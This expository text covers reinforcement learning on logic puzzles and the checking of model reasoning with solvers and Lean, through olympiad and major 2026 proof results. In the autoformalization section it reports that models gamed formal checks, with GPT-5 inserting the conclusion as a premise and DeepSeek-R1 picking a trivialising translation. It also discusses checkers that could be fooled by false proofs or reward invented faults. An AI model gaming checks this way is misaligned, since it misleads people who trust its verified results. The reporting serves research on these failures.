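Reinforcement learning from checked answers avoids the problem of faulty examples. Logic-RL, by Tian Xie and colleagues (2025), applied it to puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Suppose Zoe says that Oliver is a knave, and Oliver says that both of them are knights. Oliver can't be a knight, because then Zoe would be a knight who had falsely called him a knave. So Oliver is a knave, which makes Zoe's statement true and Zoe a knight. After training on about 5,000 such puzzles, a 7-billion-parameter model also did better on competition mathematics.

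Knights and knaves puzzles make it hard to vary one source of difficulty at a time. In *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built ScaleLogic to control both the length of the proofs and which logical words they use. In a simplified example, the model is told that Alice has fur and is a vertebrate, that anyone who has fur and is a vertebrate is a mammal, and that mammals aren't birds. It must pick the one statement out of four that follows, which here is that Alice is not a bird.

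Real ScaleLogic puzzles use random strings in place of words such as "mammal". The program builds a full proof for each of the four statements, then breaks three of the proofs by removing or reversing one fact in each. The model can't find the answer by looking for a familiar word or an obviously missing rule, so it has to work through all four statements.

The main model was Qwen3-4B, with its built-in thinking mode off. During training, it received a reward of 1 for a correct answer in the right format and 0 otherwise. The researchers then measured its average accuracy on eight sets of mathematics and science problems. Its average before training was 49.4%. Each row of the table adds one logical word to those used in the row above.

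| Logical words in the puzzles | Extra training needed when proofs become twice as deep | Average after training on proofs up to 12 steps deep (%) | Best average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| If | × 2.1 | 49.9 (16 steps) | 52.0 |
| And | × 3.2 | 51.4 | 52.0 |
| Not | × 3.4 | 51.7 | 53.9 |
| Or | × 4.3 | 54.3 | 56.2 |
| For all | × 6.1 | 57.5 | 60.1 |

The first column of numbers comes from the formula D^γ, where D is the depth of the proof. The number of training steps needed to reach 90% accuracy grows in proportion to this quantity. The exponent γ rises from 1.05 for a logic with only "if" to 2.60 for the richest logic, where doubling D multiplies the number of steps by 2^2.60, or about six.

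Richer logic takes longer to learn but carries over further. After about 100 training steps in each case, the gain was 2.3 points for "if" alone and 6.3 for the richest logic, so longer training doesn't fully explain the difference. Simply adding logical words doesn't help either. When the researchers added empty phrases such as "and True" and "or False" to the simplest puzzles, the model learned the puzzles about as fast as before. The richest level also lets one rule apply several times in the same proof, so "for all" may not account for the whole gain.

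What carried over may be the practice of dividing a problem into cases and checking each, which a logical rule with "or" in it also requires. One mathematics problem gives an example. The task is to count the whole numbers k from −500 to 500 for which the equation log(kx) = 2 log(x + 2) has exactly one solution. The equation reduces to a quadratic, and the untrained model looked only for values of k that give the quadratic a single root. It answered 2. The trained model also counted values of k that give two roots of which only one is allowed, since logarithms need positive numbers. This happens for every negative k, which together with k = 8 gives the correct answer, 501. The trained model got this right in seven of eight attempts and the untrained model in none.

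### Why imitation failed where rewards worked

Wang and colleagues also trained copies of Qwen3-4B on the same puzzles in other ways. They trained one to imitate correct proofs in English, and two by reinforcement learning with rewards unrelated to the right answer. All of them used the richest logic, with proofs up to eight steps deep. ZebraLogic, in the third column, is a set of puzzles in which clues determine, for instance, who lives in which house.

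| Training | New ScaleLogic puzzles (%) | ZebraLogic (%) | Mathematics and science (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.4 | 64.7 | 49.4 |
| Imitating proofs | 97.3 | 4.1 | 24.1 |
| Reward for format only | 37.4 | 62.5 | 49.4 |
| Random rewards | 32.2 | 61.5 | 48.1 |
| Reward for right answers | 90.3 | 75.1 | 55.7 |

The imitation model did best on the puzzles it was trained on, but its scores fell sharply on everything else, including other logic puzzles. Its 4.1% on ZebraLogic is far below what guessing would give, since the questions were multiple choice. The model had probably lost the ability to respond to anything that wasn't a ScaleLogic puzzle.

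Imitation can still work, since Morishita and colleagues' models improved after imitating similar proofs. Morishita and colleagues warn that preventing forgetting is essential, and they took steps to do so. Wang and colleagues don't report taking any, so the different results fit that warning. Imitation also replaced the model's usual way of working. Its correct solutions averaged 6.6 statements, compared with 50.5 for the model rewarded for right answers. Imitating Mentalese caused a similar collapse.

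Although the reward ignored the steps, most of them were sound. A program extracted about 89,000 simple statements from the rewarded model's correct solutions, and 94.6% of them followed from the facts in the puzzle. In 89.4% of the solutions, the statements before the answer were enough to prove it. The program skipped suppositions and more complicated sentences, and the check left out solutions with wrong answers, so these figures probably flatter the model. (Some researchers reward verified steps directly.)

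It is less clear that the *logic* caused the gain. Wang and colleagues also trained the model to find truth values that satisfy a set of formulas, which raised its mathematics and science average to 54.2%, close to the 55.7% in the table. They didn't train a comparison model with the same amount of reinforcement learning on mathematics or on puzzles that involve little logic. During training, the average response grew from 1,700 tokens to 5,600. Qwen3-4B already had a thinking mode that produces long reasoning, which the researchers had switched off, so training on the puzzles may have partly restored that behavior. The model rewarded only for format wrote shorter responses and didn't improve, as we would expect if length explains some of the gain.

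### Law, medicine and everyday questions

Mathematics is fairly close to logic, since its problems also state their premises and have one right answer. The largest ScaleLogic gains were in competition mathematics. The best model's accuracy rose from 21.7% to 43.8% on the 2024 AIME, from 42.6% to 48.2% on graduate-level science questions, and from 68.5% to 77.0% on a broader set of science and technology questions.

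That broader set comes from MMLU-Pro, which also covers law and health, but Wang and colleagues left those subjects out. Neither Cheng and colleagues nor Cao and colleagues tested law or medicine. Of these studies, the one by Cao and colleagues comes closest to everyday questions, and it found no clear benefit on average.

One of their examples suggests why. A problem in FOLIO states, wrongly, that Antarctica is located on the South Shetland Islands. It also says that Barutin Cove is on Snow Island, one of those islands. It doesn't follow that Barutin Cove is not in Antarctica, because two places can both be in the islands whether or not one contains the other. Before training on deduction, Qwen3-8B corrected the geography and answered that the conclusion was true. A copy trained on deduction wrote that it had to accept the premises "even if they might be factually wrong" and answered correctly.

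A model solving a logic puzzle should accept the premises. But if a medical record gives an adult's weight as 7 kilograms, the model should question the record before calculating a dose. As with the badge that doesn't open the door, the sensible response is to drop a premise. None of these studies tested whether practice in logic makes models worse at recognizing when to do this. It could, since the reasoning models that Ozeki and colleagues tested already followed textbook logic in many cases where people would not.

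## Checking prose reasoning with solvers

Practice in logic may make a model's prose more reliable on average, but it doesn't show whether a particular trace is sound. A solver or proof assistant can check that, given a formal version of the trace. Since 2023, researchers have built several systems that combine a language model with such a program. They differ mainly in who or what writes the formulas, and when.

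### What the solver tests

To check the last step of the sound monologue about Alex, a program sends the solver the step's two premises and the denial of its conclusion:

```
∀x (Engineer(x) → Access(x))
Engineer(alex)
¬Access(alex)
```

The solver searches for a situation in which all three formulas are true. There isn't one, so it reports "unsatisfiable", and the program accepts the step. For the faulty step, from "Alex isn't a manager" to "Alex doesn't have access", the formulas are:

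```
∀x (Manager(x) → Access(x))
¬Manager(alex)
Access(alex)
```

The last line is again the negation of the conclusion. These formulas can all be true at the same time, for instance in a company where Alex is the only employee, manages nobody and has access. The solver returns "satisfiable" and can print that situation as a counterexample, so the program rejects the step.

A step passes only if its conclusion is true in every situation where its premises are true. If every step passes, and each cites only original premises or steps that have already passed, the answer follows from the original premises. Zhang and colleagues prove this by induction along the chain of steps, assuming that the formulas translate the English faithfully, that the premises are consistent, that no step depends on itself, and that the solver and its supporting software work correctly.

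These assumptions can be false. The solver can't check whether engineers really have access. Contradictory premises, which make any conclusion provable, appear even in standard tests. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) reports seven FOLIO problems with this fault. In some of them, one premise is that James works in the lab and the next is that he doesn't.

A solver may also fail to reach a verdict. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every argument in first-order logic, whether its conclusion follows. In practice, solvers can usually decide short steps. Zhang and colleagues sent 31,588 steps written by models to two solvers, Z3 and cvc5. Both solvers reached the same verdict on each of the 30,934 steps that the software could process. The other 654 had unreadable formulas, missing references or a duplicate label. A third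 solver gave no verdict on 1,240 steps that contained "for all" or "for some". For everyday puzzles, deciding whether a step follows is therefore easier than getting the right formulas.

### Translating the whole problem

Early systems had no prose deductions to check because a solver did the deduction. In *Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023), a language model translates the problem into formal notation, a solver works out the answer, and a rule or a model turns the result back into English. The notation and solver depend on the type of problem. On five collections of puzzles, models of that period did 39.2% better on average with Logic-LM than when they answered directly, and 18.4% better than when they reasoned step by step in prose.

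If the solver couldn't run a translation, Logic-LM returned the error message to the model and prompted it for a correction. This fixes errors such as a missing bracket or an undefined variable, but it doesn't catch ↔ written in place of →, because that formula runs without an error.

LINC, which Theo Olausson and colleagues also presented in 2023, translated each problem several times, ran a theorem prover on each version and took a majority vote. With GPT-4, it beat step-by-step prose by 26 points on ProofWriter, where a program generates the puzzles, but only matched it on FOLIO, which people wrote. Olausson and colleagues sorted the translation errors into three types:

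- The formulas leave out something that the English takes for granted. If the rule covers employees, for example, no premise may say that engineers are employees.
- The choice of symbols loses something that the English states. If "Alex is a senior engineer" becomes SeniorEngineer(alex), a rule about Engineer(x) no longer applies to Alex.
- The formulas break the rules of the notation.

Step-by-step reasoning in prose failed differently, by drawing invalid conclusions or missing long chains of inference. A model reasoning in prose can also rely on a premise without stating it, such as that engineers are employees. This helps it find the answer but makes its reasoning harder to check.

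### Allowing only valid steps

LogicGuide, by Gabriel Poesia and colleagues, lets the model do its own reasoning but restricts which formal inferences it can write. The model first translates the premises into formulas. Whenever it starts a formal inference, software finds the formulas that follow in one step from those already accepted and blocks every token that would lead to anything else. In the Alex puzzle, the model could write Access(alex) but not ¬Access(alex).

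This improved accuracy by up to 35% for GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and an early Llama model. The models were also less likely to judge an argument by whether its conclusion was believable. Poesia and colleagues then trained models on certified traces that the models themselves had generated. This improved their scores on ReClor, a set of admission-test questions, even when they worked without the guide. The result is some evidence of far transfer, which was hard to find in the studies of training on logic.

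LogicGuide guarantees that steps are valid but not that they are useful, and the model still writes the premises. LogicGuide also requires control over each token as the model produces it.

### Translating each step afterwards

A checker can also leave the model alone and translate its prose once it has finished. Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VeriCoT*, do this one step at a time. A language model turns the step into a formula, and Z3 compares it with everything established so far:

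1. If the earlier formulas contradict the step, VeriCoT reports a contradiction.
2. If they entail it, the step passes.
3. If they do neither, a language model proposes extra premises from the question, a source document or common sense. The step passes if the premises are consistent with what came before and are enough to entail it. Otherwise VeriCoT reports it as ungrounded.

It reports a step as untranslatable if no usable formula results after several tries.

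In Feng and colleagues' example, Charlie was born in 2005, lives with his parent Bob, and may qualify for a benefit in 2023. The trace claims that Charlie is at most 18 in 2023. Nothing so far relates ages to birth years, so the system adds a common-sense rule that a person's age is at most the current year minus the birth year. Under this rule, a claim that Charlie is "at most 15" would be unsupported but not contradictory, although Feng and colleagues write that it would contradict the rule. The rule sets only an upper limit, so Charlie could be 12. The formula also needs a lower limit, that a person's age is at least the difference minus one, and an omission like this is easy to miss even in a worked example.

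Supplying premises is necessary because prose almost never states them all. Without this stage, only 3.3% of traces passed on ProofWriter, 2.9% on biomedical questions (BioASQ) and 0.6% on questions about tax law (SARA). But supplying premises can also let invalid reasoning pass. Suppose the faulty monologue about Alex has mentioned only managers when it concludes that Alex has no access. A model could propose the premise "only managers have access", which is consistent with everything established so far and makes the conclusion follow. The step would then pass, but it would rest on a false premise that a reader can at least see. VeriCoT can ask another language model to judge whether the source supports each premise, but there is no formal guarantee that the judgment is correct.

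Feng and colleagues call a pass a strong predictor of a right answer. They report accuracy for the traces that passed and for all traces together, from which one can work out the accuracy of those that failed:

| Questions | Traces that passed (%) | Right answers among those that passed (%) | Right answers among those that failed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 45 | 94 | 61 |
| BioASQ | 25 | 84 | 80 |
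| SARA | 15 | 87 | 79 |

The check separates right answers from wrong ones on generated puzzles, but hardly at all on biomedical questions. Most of the biomedical traces failed the check, and most of those that failed had the right answer. Some of the failed traces surely contained real gaps, but how many is unknown because nobody compared the verdicts with expert judgments of the steps.

Feng and colleagues showed the model the errors and asked for a new trace. This raised the share of ProofWriter traces that passed from 45% to 60% but did not improve the answers, whose accuracy fell slightly from 75.8% to 74.1%. The verdicts were more useful for choosing training examples. A small Qwen model trained to imitate passing traces scored 51.1% on ProofWriter, compared with 47.3% when trained on randomly chosen ones.

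*Safe* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to mathematics, with Lean in place of a solver. If a step rearranges an inequality, for example, GPT-4o writes a Lean statement with the old inequality as the premise and the new one as the goal, and a separate model tries to prove it. Each step ends in one of four states: it needs no check, the translation failed, Lean accepted a proof, or the prover found no proof. With a limited number of attempts, the prover succeeded on more than 80% of the statements.

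A missing proof is weaker evidence of an error than a solver's counterexample. The step may be wrong, but GPT-4o may also have mistranslated a correct step, or the prover may have run out of attempts. Safe therefore doesn't reject a solution just because one step lacks a proof. A small network converts the sequence of step states into a score, which Safe combines with another model's estimate of whether the solution will succeed. The combined score helps Safe choose the best of five solutions, but it gives up the guarantee that was the reason for using Lean. Geometry and combinatorics are also hard to express in Safe's Lean statements.

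### Rewarding proofs that pass

All these systems check traces from a model that learned to write for people, but reinforcement learning can teach a model to write steps that a program can check. In *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries*, Chen, Zhou and Zhang (2026) first asked Qwen2.5-7B to follow its prose with complete Lean proofs. Only 13.8% of its responses to hard ProverQA puzzles earned the full reward, and most of the proofs that worked consisted of a single all-purpose command unrelated to the prose.

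In their method, PRoSFI, the model writes its reasoning in prose and then writes the steps as four-field records like those in Zhang and colleagues' system. A solver or prover checks whether each conclusion follows, so the model doesn't have to prove anything in Lean. The reward is 1 if the answer is right and every step passes, 0.3 if the answer is right but some step fails, 0.1 if the answer is wrong but the format is right, and 0 otherwise.

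| Hard ProverQA puzzles | Right answers (%) | Right answers with sound reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.0 | 9.0 |
| Reward for right answers | 91.3 | 22.0 |
| PRoSFI | 93.0 | 76.1 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning doubled the number of right answers, but most of them still came with bad arguments. One model reasoned that Miracle is community-oriented, hence not self-centered, hence selfless, without using the premises that settle the question. PRoSFI kept the accuracy and made the arguments much better. It did the same on knights-and-knaves puzzles. On puzzles with eight characters, more than in training, 80.9% of its solutions were sound, compared with 47.9% for ordinary reinforcement learning.

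A language model judged soundness in these tests. Chen and colleagues checked its verdicts by hand on ten responses from each method and found them accurate but slightly too strict.

### PROOF-R1

PRoSFI gives one reward to the whole response, so a single bad step also lowers the reward for the good steps. It also rewards true but useless steps. Zhang and colleagues designed PROOF-R1 to assign credit step by step.

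Each step is a triple (D, c, ρ), where D lists the lines the step depends on, c is its conclusion and ρ names the rule. While checking a trace, the program keeps a store of verified conclusions, which starts empty. It looks up each line in D among the original premises and the store, and asks Z3 whether those lines entail c. If they do, c enters the store and later steps can cite it. (A second, stricter store admits only conclusions that also fit the named rule.)

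In one puzzle, Jayceon either has raw talent or is dedicated, but not both, and he has no raw talent. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B concluded that he is not dedicated. Z3 found a counterexample, so this conclusion was not added to the store, and the next step failed because it relied on that conclusion. After training, the model correctly concluded that he is dedicated and used that to reach the right answer.

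Each step scores 0 if it is malformed, 0.1 if its conclusion doesn't follow, 0.3 if the conclusion follows but the rule is wrong or the step just repeats something, and 1 if it passes every test. Because some rules are harder to apply than others, the program subtracts a running average of recent scores for the same rule from the step's score.

Credit for the answer is separate. Starting from the final line, the program traces the dependencies backwards and marks every step that the answer rests on. Only those steps receive the usual score for a right or wrong answer. The total for a step is

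credit = 3 · (step score − average for its rule) + answer score, if the answer rests on the step

Suppose two attempts in eight are right, so that a right attempt scores about +1.7, as in the earlier example of reinforcement learning. Suppose also that the average for the rule is 0.6. In a right attempt, the credits would be:

| Step | From the check | From the answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes, and the answer rests on it | +1.2 | +1.7 | +2.9 |
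| Passes, but the answer doesn't need it | +1.2 | 0 | +1.2 |
| Doesn't follow, but the answer rests on it | −1.5 | +1.7 | +0.2 |
| Doesn't follow, and the answer doesn't need it | −1.5 | 0 | −1.5 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning would give all four steps +1.7. Under this formula, PROOF-R1 can still slightly encourage an invalid step that leads to a rare right answer, because it marks supporting steps by what they cite, not by whether they passed. Zhang and colleagues mention further limits on the credits, which may prevent this.

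The next table compares training methods on ProverQA at all levels of difficulty. "Follows" is the percentage of steps that follow from the verified lines they cite, and "fits rule" is the percentage that also apply the rule they name.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B: right answers | Qwen2.5-7B: follows | Qwen2.5-7B: fits rule | Qwen3-8B: follows | Qwen3-8B: fits rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of verified proofs | 47.0 | 66.4 | 19.9 | 83.0 | 63.9 |
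| Reward for format and right answers | 47.3 | 68.1 | 12.5 | 94.2 | 82.2 |
| PRoSFI | 59.6 | 62.6 | 15.2 | 95.1 | 89.3 |
| PROOF-R1 | 62.8 | 70.2 | 41.2 | 96.6 | 94.4 |

PROOF-R1 came first in every column. Qwen3-8B answered about 96% of the puzzles correctly after either of the other kinds of reinforcement learning, which left little room to improve its answers but some to improve its proofs. Most of the improvement in Qwen2.5-7B was in naming rules, and giving a valid step the wrong name makes a proof untidy without making its conclusion doubtful. PROOF-R1 raised the share of steps that followed from the lines they cited by only 2.6 points, from 67.6%, but more than doubled the share that fitted the named rule, from 18.9%.

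The comparison with the other methods is less reliable than the table suggests. On hard ProverQA puzzles, Chen and colleagues report accuracy above 90% for both ordinary reinforcement learning and PRoSFI. Zhang and colleagues, who started from the same model, report 23.5% for ordinary reinforcement learning, 38.6% for PRoSFI and only 44.9% for PROOF-R1. Their result for ordinary reinforcement learning is worse than chance, since guessing among their three options would be right a third of the time.

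Several differences could explain the gap. Chen and colleagues removed the puzzles whose answer is "uncertain", and their ordinary method didn't have to produce structured records. Zhang and colleagues had to rebuild PRoSFI from its description, and they trained only a small set of added parameters on smaller batches. PROOF-R1 may still be the better method, but a fair test would train both until they stop improving.

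Zhang and colleagues also tested the models trained on ProverQA on two other collections, without further training:

| Problems | Model | Right answers (%) | Follows (%) | Fits rule (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOLIO | Qwen3-8B, before | 88.9 | 64.5 | 38.9 |
| FOLIO | Qwen3-8B, PROOF-R1 | 90.9 | 82.6 | 59.7 |
| ProofWriter | Qwen3-8B, before | 80.9 | 77.1 | 51.8 |
| ProofWriter | Qwen3-8B, PROOF-R1 | 94.9 | 97.6 | 85.5 |

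The two-point gain in FOLIO accuracy amounts to three more correct answers out of 153, but the reasoning steps improved much more. Some FOLIO proofs need rules that ProverQA doesn't use, such as inferring "something is A" from "this is A". The prompt listed those rules, and 86.2% of the steps that used them followed logically, up from 63.2%. The weaker Qwen2.5-7B gained 13 points in FOLIO accuracy, but the share of its steps that followed logically barely changed, from 69.0% to 69.3%. These tests didn't include PRoSFI or ordinary reinforcement learning.

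After PROOF-R1 training, Qwen3-8B wrote about 1,200 tokens per response. LogicAgent, a system that calls the model repeatedly and uses solvers, was slightly more accurate but needed about 12,600. Training doesn't guarantee that the model's proofs are valid, so a user who wants that guarantee must run the checker on each new proof.

### The premises arrive in formal notation

PRoSFI and PROOF-R1 avoid the problem that limited the earlier systems, because their prompts supply the premises and the possible answers as formulas. The model has to write formulas for its own conclusions, but it can reuse the symbols it was given.

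Outside a test, nobody supplies those formulas. An employee who asks about a colleague's building pass will describe the rules in English and leave some out. The results therefore show that a model can learn to build checkable proofs once somebody has formalised the problem, but not that it can do so from ordinary text. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their tests leave out ambiguity and unstated background knowledge.

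### How often translation goes wrong

*Autoformalization* is automatic translation into a formal language. The survey *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026) reports that the field has no agreed formulation of the task for first-order logic, so error rates from different studies are hard to compare. *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?* (2025) argues that flaws in two common test collections, FOLIO and MALLS, may have misled researchers about how well models translate.

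Kim and colleagues provide the most detailed measurements. They gave GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, both from 2025, 303 English problems from FOLIO and Multi-LogiEval and asked them to write the premises, the conclusion and a proof in Lean. Lean accepted between 95% and 99% of the files. Answers of "true" or "false" were correct 94% to 98% of the time, and the models answered "uncertain" when they found no proof. Even when told which answer to prove, they usually reported failure instead of inventing premises.

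Another language model then examined 124 wrong answers with accepted proofs and found a mistranslation in 29 of them, or 23%. The most common fault, in 11 cases, was adding world knowledge that the problem didn't state. Others included translating "all" as "some" and reversing an "if" statement.

A valid proof from a faithful translation can't establish a wrong answer, so in each of the 95 cases judged faithful, either the official answer was wrong, the English was ambiguous or contradictory, or the judge missed a mistranslation. All of these happened at least occasionally. In a hand check of 50 verdicts, Kim and colleagues found six errors that the judge missed. They give no error rate for translations behind right answers, so the overall rate is unknown.

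Splitting the work into two stages made things worse. The model first wrote the formulas and then, in a new request, had to prove the conclusion without changing them. GPT-5 added premises in 107 of 909 attempts, about 12%, and in more than half of those cases the new premise was the conclusion. Software can catch this by comparing the files from the two stages. DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed the formulas at the second stage, but it made errors at the first, which this comparison can't catch.

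In one problem, the premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the model must decide whether it won the most in the last summer Olympics. A sound proof needs a rule that connects Tokyo with the last summer Olympics. GPT-5 translated the premise correctly but couldn't finish the proof. It then added the conclusion as a premise, yet answered "uncertain". DeepSeek-R1 translated "in Tokyo" as "in the last Olympics", so the premise and the conclusion became the same formula. Lean accepted the proof and the answer was right, so the mistake didn't show in the result.

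Translating single steps is easier than translating whole problems, but the translations can still be wrong. *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (2026) translates single steps to check prose arguments about computer programs. Its researchers inspected the formulas by hand and found that the model sometimes confused a change in a program's state with an equation. In many programming languages, for example, `x = x + 1` tells the computer to increase x by one. Read as an equation, it is false for every number, so any conclusion follows from it. A bad translation can make the checker pass a faulty step, as here, or reject a sound one. Passing a faulty step is worse, because a rejection at least prompts someone to look again, while a step that passes appears to have been verified.

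Newer models probably translate better than GPT-5 did. But a lower error rate won't make the remaining errors easier to find, because no program can check a formula against the meaning of an English sentence the way Lean checks a proof against its rules.

### What a checked summary says about the prose

The checker in PRoSFI and PROOF-R1 examines only the structured records. A response with sound records would still get full marks even if the prose before them contained the "manager" fallacy.

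PROOF-R1's training makes this quite possible. Its credits apply only to the text of the records. The prose isn't rewarded or penalized for its content, though a small penalty across the whole response discourages the model from moving far from how it originally wrote. The prose may still improve, since the same parameters produce both the prose and the records, and good prose makes good records easier to write. But Zhang and colleagues didn't measure whether it does.

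PRoSFI rewards the whole response, including the prose, but Chen and colleagues warn that verified records don't guarantee sound reasoning, because the records may not cover all of it. They find that passing the solver's check correlates much more closely with the judge's verdict on soundness than a correct answer does. But when they checked ten responses from the trained model by hand, three were entirely correct, two had minor slips and five contained an invalid deduction. They don't report how many of those five had passed the solver, so the hand check doesn't show how often invalid reasoning accompanies verified records.

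This may not matter for checkability, because a reader who has a verified proof from correct premises can ignore the monologue, just as a reader of a published proof doesn't need the author's rough notes. It matters a lot for faithfulness, because the records could be a tidy justification for an answer the model reached in some other way. Researchers could insert an error into the prose and check whether the records change, as in the faithfulness test described earlier, but none of these studies did. VeriCoT and Safe do test the prose itself, but their verdicts depend on a translation that may be wrong.

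A model's prose reasoning can also reveal translation errors that are not visible in the formal proof. In the Tokyo problem, DeepSeek-R1 wrote in its monologue that reading the premise as a claim about the event "would make the theorem trivial", and then chose that reading. In another problem, it translated "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores, and this was also in its monologue. Lean accepted the files in both cases, and the judge, which saw the premises and the Lean code but not the monologue, missed both errors.

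## Formal and prose proofs in mathematics

Translation errors are less of a danger in mathematics than in puzzles about medals or building passes, because mathematicians share exact definitions and can agree on the formal version of a famous statement before anyone proves it. Researchers have also taken both formal and prose reasoning further in mathematics than in any other field. In 2025 models reached gold-medal scores with proofs in English, and in 2026 a mathematician released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis written entirely in Lean code.

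### How Lean accepts a proof

Here is part of the Alex puzzle in Lean. The first line states the theorem and the second proves it. (Earlier lines would introduce Alex and the two properties.)

```
theorem alex_has_access (rule : ∀ x, Engineer x → Access x) (fact : Engineer alex) : Access alex :=
  rule alex fact
```

Lean treats a proof of "if A then B" as a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. So `rule` takes a person and a proof that this person is an engineer, and returns a proof that the person has access. The second line applies `rule` to `alex` and `fact`. Lean infers what the result proves and accepts the theorem because it matches `Access alex`.

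The mistake about managers fails this test. Suppose `rule` is about managers and `fact` is a proof that Alex is *not* a manager. Then `rule alex` needs a proof that Alex is a manager, so Lean reports an error when it is given `fact` instead.

In longer proofs, people and models mostly write *tactics*, commands such as "simplify" or "split into cases", which build the full expression for them. A small program called the *kernel* then checks the expression, so a faulty tactic can waste time but can't make the kernel accept a false theorem.

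Checking proofs in Lean gives reinforcement learning an exact reward of 1 if Lean accepts the proof and 0 if it doesn't. Unlike a reward for correct final answers, it depends on every step, and it also works for problems that begin "Prove that", which have no final answer to compare. But it gives no credit for a proof with one small gap.

### Olympiad problems

The International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, has six problems worth seven points each, given in two sessions of four and a half hours each.

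Google DeepMind's 2024 system AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean. For training, a language model translated about a million prose problems into some 80 million formal ones, which AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove. Mistranslations did little harm because AlphaProof could still practice on the resulting problems. It searches for a proof one tactic at a time, much as DeepMind's earlier programs searched for moves in chess and Go. For the hardest contest problems, it also generated millions of variants and trained on them before solving the original, as DeepMind explained in *Nature* in November 2025. People translated the contest problems into Lean. AlphaProof solved three, and a separate geometry system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved a fourth.

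A year later DeepMind switched to prose. Deep Think, a version of its Gemini model, read the 2025 problems and wrote its proofs in English, as did an experimental model from OpenAI. ByteDance entered Seed-Prover, which writes its proofs in Lean. It first proves smaller results, called lemmas, and revises its attempts based on Lean's error messages.

| System | Language of the proofs | Points out of 42 | Time | Grading |
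|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof with AlphaGeometry 2 (2024) | Lean and a geometry notation | 28 | Up to three days for one problem | Software checked the proofs, and two mathematicians awarded the points |
| Gemini Deep Think (2025) | Prose | 35 | The contest's time limit | The Olympiad's own coordinators |
| OpenAI's model (2025) | Prose | 35 | The contest's time limit | Three former medalists, for OpenAI |
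| Seed-Prover (2025) | Lean and a geometry notation | 30 | Three days | Software checked the complete proofs |

AlphaProof scored one point short of a gold medal, and the gold cutoff in 2025 was 35 points. Seed-Prover solved another problem after the deadline, bringing its total to five out of six, the same as the two prose systems. Harmonic's Aristotle also solved five. It works in both media, drafting lemmas informally, translating them into Lean and searching for formal proofs.

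On the 2025 problems, the prose systems did better in less time. This is only a rough comparison of the media, since the companies used different models and amounts of computing power. The two media also overlap more than the table shows, because Seed-Prover writes a long chain of thought as well as Lean code. Still, DeepMind had tried both, and with prose it no longer needed experts to translate the problems or days to search for proofs, but people had to read and grade every proof.

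### A trained checker for prose proofs

DeepSeek tried to automate the grading of proofs. To build DeepSeekMath-V2, Shao and colleagues (2025) had experts grade proofs written by models: 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for a sound one with minor errors or missing details, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. They then trained a language model to check proofs by listing their faults and predicting their grades.

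This training could reward a checker for giving a bad proof the right low grade even if it had made up the faults it reported. The researchers therefore trained a second model to judge whether the reported faults were real, and made the checker's reward depend on that judgment too. The average quality of the checker's reports, as scored by the second model, rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

The checker then supplied the reward for a model that writes proofs and grades its own work. About three quarters of the reward came from the checker's grade for the proof, and the rest from how well the model had assessed itself. A model that wrote a worthless proof and graded it as worthless would receive a reward of about 0.24, but it would receive nothing if it graded the same proof as perfect.

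DeepSeekMath-V2 solved five of the six problems from the 2025 Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a contest for North American undergraduates in which the best human score was 90. On hard problems it wrote many proofs, checked each one dozens of times and revised the best of them.

Such a checker needs no formalisation, and it can give partial credit, which Lean can't. But its verdict is a prediction, and a model that trains against it learns to write proofs that it accepts. These could include false proofs if the checker tends to miss some kind of error. Running the check 64 times catches careless slips but not errors of that kind, because every run uses the same model.

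### Navier–Stokes: an argument first, then Lean

By 2026 models were proving results that mathematicians had sought for decades. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations for fluid flow can break down. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), they can, because a fluid that starts at rest, under a smooth outside force, can form a vortex that shrinks as its speed grows without limit in a finite time.

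OpenAI used about 10,000 agents, copies of an unreleased model that could message one another, read saved web pages and run code. They reached the proof after about 88 hours. A different model, GPT-6 Astra, then formalised and verified it in Lean in 17 hours. The argument therefore existed before the finished Lean proof, but the agents may have checked parts of it formally along the way. OpenAI doesn't explain how the agents wrote their 2.7 million messages or whether the code they ran included Lean.

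OpenAI published a paper and Lean code, but the proofs in them are not quite the same. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares the two. One lemma in the paper bounds the first m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another. The closest Lean theorem needs m + 5 because it sums a different series. A bound on the effect of pressure also has a different formula and a different proof in Lean.

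Their simplest example shows how this can happen. The claim is that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They wrote a faulty proof that factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because it equals −1 at x = 0, where the original equals 1. When they asked ChatGPT to write this argument in Lean, it used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted "the proof" would think the faulty version was sound.

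The mismatch matters to anyone who wants to use a lemma from OpenAI's paper, because Lean may have checked only a weaker one. It doesn't affect the theorem, which the Lean proof establishes independently, and Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the paper contains an error. They also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. That result covers every possible text, so it doesn't show how often a model will mistranslate an ordinary paper.

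### How Alpöge and Claude worked

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, describes where the zeta function equals zero. This function encodes the prime numbers. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's model Claude. The proof also covers the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which concern primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15 and so on.

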